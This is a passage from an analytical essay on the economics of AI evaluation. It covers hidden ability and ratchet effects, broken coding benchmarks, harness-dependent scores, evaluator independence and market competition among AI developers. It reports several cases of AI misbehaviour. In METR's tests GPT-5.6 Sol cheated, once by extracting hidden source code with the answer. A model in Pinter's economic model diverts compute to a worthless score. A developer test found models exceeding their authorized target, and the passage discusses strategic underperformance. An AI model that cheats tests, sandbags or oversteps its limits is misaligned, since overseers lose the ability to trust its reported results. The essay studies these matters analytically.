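The first two versions would show whether a model holds back because of the second stage. The third would show whether a rival firm removes the reason to hold back, as it did for the French students. The fourth is needed because a model might associate competition with hard work and produce 100 whenever the instructions mention another employer. A model that understood the incentives would still produce 50 when its secret was about the location.

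The experimenter would have to change the setting and the amounts, since the original game may be in a model's training data. The experiment would also need many different models, because running one model a thousand times would be more like watching one student play a thousand rounds than recruiting a thousand students. In some versions, the model should learn from experience how firms behave, because telling it that they raise the fee after high output would come close to telling it what to do.

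For the payoffs to matter, the experimenter would have to tell the model to earn as much as possible. This instruction suits tests of AI systems that negotiate or work for a business, because the business gives them a similar goal. If such systems held back with one buyer and stopped holding back when a second arrived, the economic theory would apply to them whether or not they had goals of their own.

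The game would be much weaker evidence about a model that hides a dangerous ability from its developer. Such a model has no second principal to turn to, and its goal of protecting itself would have to come from something other than its instructions. A better test of that case would repeat Chaudhary's comparison using current models, without assigning them a goal, and with a warning they had good reason to believe.

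## Track records and competition in the market for AI systems

Most companies that buy an AI system cannot run experiments like these before they sign a contract, so they rely on track records, such as scores on public tests, results for other customers and reports by outside evaluators. In the models of competition, it mattered who could see a worker's output, but nobody doubted what the output was, since a foreman could count 90 pieces. With AI systems, people can look at the same test and disagree about what the system achieved.

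### Two faulty coding tests

Developers and buyers often compare AI models by their scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks. One benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, contains 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. The model reads a description of each problem and changes the code, and it succeeds if the new code passes tests that the model has not seen.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's problems, which an older OpenAI model had not solved consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4 per cent. Often the tests required something the description did not mention, such as a particular function name, so they rejected working fixes.

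These faults make models look worse than they are, but OpenAI also found a problem with the opposite effect. Every leading model it examined could recite some of the original fixes or problem descriptions, so the models had evidently seen them in training. OpenAI's own GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible.

The 59.4 per cent is 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the whole benchmark. A model that had never seen the answers would fail most of them, so it could hardly score much above 84 per cent. The best score had risen from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, and OpenAI concluded that such gains increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training.

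OpenAI stopped reporting these scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks. The Center for AI Safety, a research organization, switched its public dashboard to the same benchmark and explained why in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months.

OpenAI then audited SWE-bench Pro too, and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a largely automated review judged 200 of the 731 tasks to be broken, and that a panel of engineers put the number at 249.

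Some of the tests were too strict, and others were so lax that an incomplete fix could pass. If all 200 tasks had been impossible, no model could have scored above 73 per cent. The leading model scored higher, so it must have passed some of them, perhaps because the tests were lax or because it guessed or remembered what the tests required. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the code's change history.

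Anyone could rerun the public tasks in either benchmark to check the scores, but this would only have reproduced the faults. Finding the faults took teams of engineers, which few buyers could afford, and the company that paid for those teams was competing on the same benchmarks.

### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. ARC Prize, the organization behind the test, ran GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses, the software that passes a model information and stores what it will need later. With the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The second harness, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

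The table shows some results from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The reasoning effort setting controls how long the model thinks.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness (rounded) | Cost, Provider Adapter (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
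| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The harness affected Astra's score far more than reasoning effort did. Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and reasoning effort set to none than with the standard harness and maximum effort.

OpenAI had noticed the same thing in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that preserving reasoning and condensing the history raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent on the public games. OpenAI wants evaluators to use these settings because its own products do. ARC Prize prefers the standard harness for comparing developers because every model then plays under the same conditions. A company choosing between two developers needs that comparison, but one that already uses OpenAI's products would learn more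 from the adapter score.

Comparisons between models can mislead when their scores come from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, although Sol had used the standard harness. TNW had made the same comparison in its own launch coverage. When both models used the same harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent, which is still a very large improvement.

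Other companies' software can make a similar difference. Strands Agents claims that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95 per cent with the Strands harness, compared with the 30.16 per cent on record. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, but if it is even roughly right, the buyer of an AI system has to ask who built the harness as well as who trained the model.

### What counts as success

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had a more basic difficulty measuring the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness, so the estimate depended on how METR treated the attempts in which it cheated. On one task, for instance, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away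 the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure reliably |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it did not consider any of these figures robust. A buyer who wants working software would probably agree with METR's usual rule, but someone worried about what the model could do if it ignored its instructions might see the same cheating as evidence of skill.

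The report also raised a question about METR's independence, because OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve it before METR could publish it. According to METR, both sides understood that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and METR did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that rested on non-public information, and METR warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

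### Records that go out of date

A tyre builder who is fast this month will almost certainly be fast next month. But an AI developer may replace its model within months, and the new version may be better at most tasks but worse at the one a particular customer cares about. Even if the model stays the same, changing the harness or prompt can make past performance an unreliable guide to future performance, as the ARC-AGI-3 scores show. METR also believes that the wording of its instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

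The ratchet effect depends on private information that persists, so a test score for one model version gives a buyer little to use against the developer later. But if a buyer learns that a developer has low costs because of unusually efficient engineers or cheap computing, those costs will probably still be low when the next version comes out. A developer therefore has more reason to hide its costs than its test scores.

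Unreliable track records also make one of the earlier dangers less likely. In the calculation where both firms could see a worker's output, the firms could keep the fee high only if each was over 90 per cent sure that the worker was capable. Buyers will rarely be that sure of an AI developer, because its results depend so much on the harness and the scoring.

### How competitive the market is

Epoch AI, a research organization, combines many benchmarks into a single index of ability. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, but no later model has led for much more than three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024 and that the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. (Some of these changes may have been between two models from the same company, which would not have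 given buyers a new supplier.)

Buyers who don't need the best model have more choice. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have been about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. It also estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023.

A downloadable model limits what a buyer will pay for a better one. Suppose the leading model is worth $100,000 a month to a company, while a downloadable model is worth $80,000 and costs $10,000 to run. The downloadable model yields a net $70,000, so the company would pay at most $30,000 for the leading one. It would pay more if it had already built its software around the leading model and would have to rebuild it to switch. An index of ability cannot measure this switching cost.

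Prices have also fallen quickly. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given level of performance falls almost 32-fold a year for more capable models and about 1.7-fold for the weakest. After one year, a $100 job would cost about $3 at the faster rate and $59 at the slower one. The slower rate is close to estimates of how quickly AI models are becoming more energy-efficient, so for the weakest models, competition may simply be passing on lower costs. The study also finds that much of the apparent progress on some benchmarks came from using more expensive models.

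Epoch AI interprets falling prices as a sign of both a more competitive market and large gains in efficiency. But a monopolist whose costs fell would usually lower its prices too, though by less, so evidence about profit margins would be more convincing. Current list prices are also inconclusive. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, notes that GPT-6 Astra costs the same as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, at $10 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of input and $50 per million of output. Developers might charge the same because they compete closely or because they have learned not to undercut each other.

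These figures are mostly about competition among developers, who do the work. That competition resembles the food-stand market with two workers for each firm, where able workers showed their ability but earned less than when they could hide it. Having many customers would protect a developer only if it could not serve them all.

### Paying for results

A developer that charges by the token is paid for what its model reads and writes, whether or not the answer is useful. This is closer to an hourly wage than to a piece rate, and the developer can earn less if a task takes fewer tokens. In games that Astra solved with both harnesses at the same effort, the adapter used 49 per cent fewer tokens, so the customer would pay less for the same result. A developer with no competitors might be slow to introduce such a saving.

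Under a pay-per-result contract, the buyer pays only when the system completes a task. The ratchet effect is more likely here because the buyer can see from the bill exactly how well the system works. In an invented example, an airline pays a developer $2 for every customer request that the developer's system resolves without human help. Each resolved request costs the developer $1. The airline expects the system to resolve 30,000 requests a month, but it can resolve 40,000.

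If the developer resolves all 40,000 requests, it makes a profit of $40,000 a month in the first year. The airline then sees that the work is easier than it thought and renews at $1.40, which leaves the developer $16,000 a month in the second year and an average of $28,000 a month over the two years. If the developer instead stops at 30,000 requests, it can make $30,000 a month in both years.

But holding back is risky if a rival could win the second contract by resolving more requests. Suppose the airline would certainly keep a developer that resolved 40,000. Holding back to 30,000 would then leave the developer worse off if it created more than about a 13 per cent chance of losing that contract. New models come out so often that the risk may well be higher, unless switching systems would cost the airline a great deal.

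No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have recorded whether good results led buyers to demand lower prices when such contracts came up for renewal. The tree planters' experiment suggests comparing developers whose price was fixed for several years with developers whose price was due for review, to see whether the second group improved more slowly before the review.

### Why developers overstate

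A developer that wants customers usually gains by making its model look better than it is. This incentive is the reverse of the ratchet effect and closer to career concerns. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may cherry-pick the results they report, and it adds its own tests and independent rankings to reduce the bias.

Developers can also choose or design the test. On its launch page for Astra, OpenAI reports a new test of whether a model facing a very hard or impossible task goes beyond its authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without the safeguards it has in normal use, and Astra never did. The result may be accurate, but OpenAI designed and ran the test, and it sells the model.

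A score can also overstate a system's ability unintentionally, as the coding benchmarks show. A buyer who sees only the score cannot tell whether the system worked out the answers or had memorized them.

OpenAI's audits suggest that developers don't always prefer flattering numbers. OpenAI gave up a benchmark on which its models scored well, then retracted its advice about the replacement. It may have lost little, since its rivals' scores were just as doubtful and high scores had become common, but it could have said nothing if it only wanted to look good.

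### When understating might pay

A developer has the opposite incentive when showing an ability brings new duties. For example, OpenAI's own policy, the Preparedness Framework, bases the safeguards a model needs on what the model can do. If a model seems to fall short of a threshold, the developer may be able to release it sooner and to more people.

Laws often use a trigger that does not depend on test results. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. California's SB 53 reserves its strictest duties for developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations for a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. Under rules like these, a developer gains nothing by failing a test, but it might train a slightly smaller model or dispute how to count the operations.

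Triggers based on computing and revenue are easier to check than ones based on ability, but they are only loosely related to danger. As developers get more from the same amount of computing, a model below the threshold may have abilities that only larger models had before. The EU also lets a developer argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, which gives the developer some reason to play down what the model can do.

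OpenAI's recent conduct is hard to reconcile with the idea that developers routinely hide dangerous abilities to avoid restrictions. In February 2026, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model with High cyber capability, as a precaution. In September, in *Path to Astra*, it named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level, the highest in its framework, and said it would limit the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. This was costly, and no test score forced OpenAI to do it.

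OpenAI may have had reasons other than candor for these declarations. Outside evaluators or a serious incident might have exposed the ability anyway, and a reputation for concealment could do the company more harm than a delay. The word "Critical" may also attract some customers to a company that sells cyber defense. OpenAI wrote the framework and can change it, so the declarations are weak evidence of how a developer would respond to a strict regulator. They are still evidence against a strong ratchet effect in the one area where a leading developer has faced the choice publicly, although we would not see the cases in which a developer had kept quiet.

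### Evaluators who know less than developers

METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. METR did not trust its own time-horizon figures, so it relied partly on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. Evaluators often depend on developers in this way because developers have more data and more tests.

Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Strategic Evaluation*, model an evaluator who wants AI models to do well on everything that matters to society but knows only some of the relevant tasks, while the developer may know of others. If the evaluator publishes a fixed list of tasks, the developer will train for those and may neglect the rest. Truong and colleagues prove that when the evaluator's list is incomplete, no fixed, published test can guarantee the best result for society.

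One proposed remedy is to keep the test secret and draw its tasks at random. The developer then has to prepare for any task it thinks might come up, which may include tasks the evaluator has never heard of but the developer believes it might know. The result is best for society if the developer's guesses about what will be tested match how much each task matters, and the possible loss grows in proportion to the mismatch.

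A secret test does not stay secret if the evaluator uses it every week and the developer sees which tasks came up. Using more tasks each time makes the score less noisy but reveals the test faster. In one version of the model, if N is the number of relevant tasks and m the number of tasks the developer has observed so far, the most that society can lose is proportional to

m/(m + N).

Suppose there are 1,000 relevant tasks and the standard deviation of a model's scores across them is 20 points (both figures are invented). An evaluator who uses 20 tasks a week reveals 1,040 in a year, and the fraction reaches 51 per cent. With five tasks a week it reaches 21 per cent, but the typical error in each weekly score doubles from about 4.5 points to 9. Truong and colleagues find that the evaluator can avoid this tradeoff in the long run only by continuing to add new kinds of task, not just new questions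 of the same kind.

After its audits, OpenAI also called for more privately written tests. Keeping a test from the public may prevent it from being accidentally copied into the training data. But a test that a developer writes or pays for is not hidden from that developer, so it cannot create the uncertainty that Truong and colleagues rely on.

Their model covers abilities that a developer neglects, but not abilities that it hides. The developer is rewarded for its score, so it always wants to score as high as possible. If high scores led to stricter duties, it would want to do badly on some tasks, and a secret test might then help for another reason. A developer that knew the list of tasks could train its model to fail only the ones that triggered the duties. Without the list, it would have to weaken the model more broadly, and customers might notice.

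### Competition between models with different aims

Researchers have also recently modeled whether competition improves how AI systems behave. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) consider a user who can choose among several AI models, none of which is perfectly aligned with her goals. In their example, a doctor consults AI models about treatments. Each model favors better treatment, other things being equal, but also favors its sponsor's drugs.

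No single model has the doctor's aims, but if every drug company sponsors one, the biases cancel out when we average the models' aims, because any sale one company gains is lost by another. Collina and colleagues require only that some weighted average of the models' aims comes close to the user's. In their simplest game, each company commits to how its model will answer, and the user then tests all the models and chooses the one that serves her best.

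Suppose the doctor's results are worth 0.7 to her on a scale from 0 to 1, and a perfectly aligned model would raise that value to 0.9. Suppose also that the companies' aims average out exactly to hers. Any company could offer the perfect model, and the doctor would choose it. The companies' average payoff would then also rise from 0.7 to 0.9, so at least one of them would gain by making the offer. A result of 0.7 therefore cannot be an equilibrium. If the average of their aims differs from hers by at most ε, she is sure of at least 0.9 − 2ε.

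The result depends on the companies having different biases. If every company wanted doctors to prescribe more drugs than patients need, no average of their aims would match the doctor's, and adding another company of the same kind would not help. Collina and colleagues tested the averaging condition with 100 versions of a prompt that asked a language model to rate films. A weighted combination of the ratings predicted average human ratings with over 70 per cent less error than the best single version. Real developers' biases may vary less than the mistakes produced by rewording a prompt, because developers may have the same commercial reasons to mislead.

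The model does not address hidden ability. The user knows how each AI model will answer and can work out how much it will help her. The companies also fix their answers in advance, so nobody can use a good result against them later. Experts found the coding and puzzle scores hard to interpret, so an ordinary buyer would struggle to choose the best AI model as reliably as this user does.

### Market prices and wasted computing

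*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter 2026) examines how an AI system divides a given amount of computing capacity provided by a company. The system's objective combines the company's profit with a score that is worthless to the company, such as one earned by passing a test without solving the underlying problem. GPT-5.6 Sol behaved similarly in METR's tests. The owner knows the system's objective but cannot control how it divides its capacity.

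If b is the capacity that the system diverts to the useless score, it stops diverting more when

m × (extra profit from one more unit of useful work) = ψ/(b₀ + b).

The left side is what the company would lose from another diverted unit, where m is the share of income that people can expect to keep after allowing for a disaster that would hit all companies at once. The right side is the system's gain from the useless score, which shrinks as b grows. The constant ψ sets how much weight the system gives that score, and b₀ sets how quickly the gain shrinks.

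The system diverts 20 units if ψ is 30 and b₀ is 10 (both invented values), the extra profit is 1 and there is no risk of disaster. If all the systems in the economy divert more, companies have less useful AI work to combine with human labor, so they hire fewer people and wages fall. Lower wages make the remaining AI work more profitable. If the extra profit rises to 1.2, each system would divert only 15 units. Pinter calls this effect price discipline.

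Diversion also makes the common disaster more likely. If there is a 20 per cent chance of losing half of all income, m falls to 0.9. The system would then divert about 18 units instead of 15, because the disaster reduces profits but not the system's score. With stronger feedback, the economy can have two stable outcomes, one with little diversion and a worse one with a great deal. The expectation of disaster helps to sustain the worse outcome.

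Better monitoring does not always help. If every company pays to check its systems more closely, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable, which partly undoes the benefit. Pinter finds that companies could do better by moving some spending from new capacity to checking. Pinter asked leading language models for plausible values to use in the model, and their central estimates implied little diversion. This is weak evidence, since the language models' estimates of how often systems like them misbehave may be unreliable, and Pinter presents it as exploratory.

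In Pinter's model, the owner's problem is that the system's actions may be hidden or uncontrollable. Everyone knows the system's capacity and goals, so it has no hidden ability and does not risk a harder target by performing well. Market discipline also works only if the system already values profit.

### Speed against safety

Competition can also make developers less careful. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each company divides limited resources between speed and safety. If the same total resources are spread over more companies, the companies put a larger share into speed, and a disaster becomes more likely once one of them succeeds.

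Companies may go on racing even when they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. In an invented example, winning is worth $100 billion if all goes well, and there is a 40 per cent chance of a disaster that would cost every company $200 billion. The winner would lose $20 billion on average, but a company that dropped out would lose $80 billion on average if a rival won, because the disaster would hit it too. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that companies race in this way once their number passes a critical level. Giving each company more resources makes a disaster less likely below that level and more likely above it.

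Commitment can help here, as it can at the food stand, but the promise is to rivals. If one company can convincingly bind itself to move more slowly, the others have less reason to hurry, as the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* explains. However, *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that competing companies may also release AI systems too late, because each would rather learn from its rivals' experiments than take the first risk.

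Neither study is about hidden ability or identifies a reason for a company to do worse than it can, but a race could leave abilities undiscovered. A developer that spends less on safety will probably test its models less thoroughly, and may then release one with a dangerous ability it doesn't know about. A promise not to raise the developer's duties would not help, because the developer has nothing to reveal until it runs the tests.
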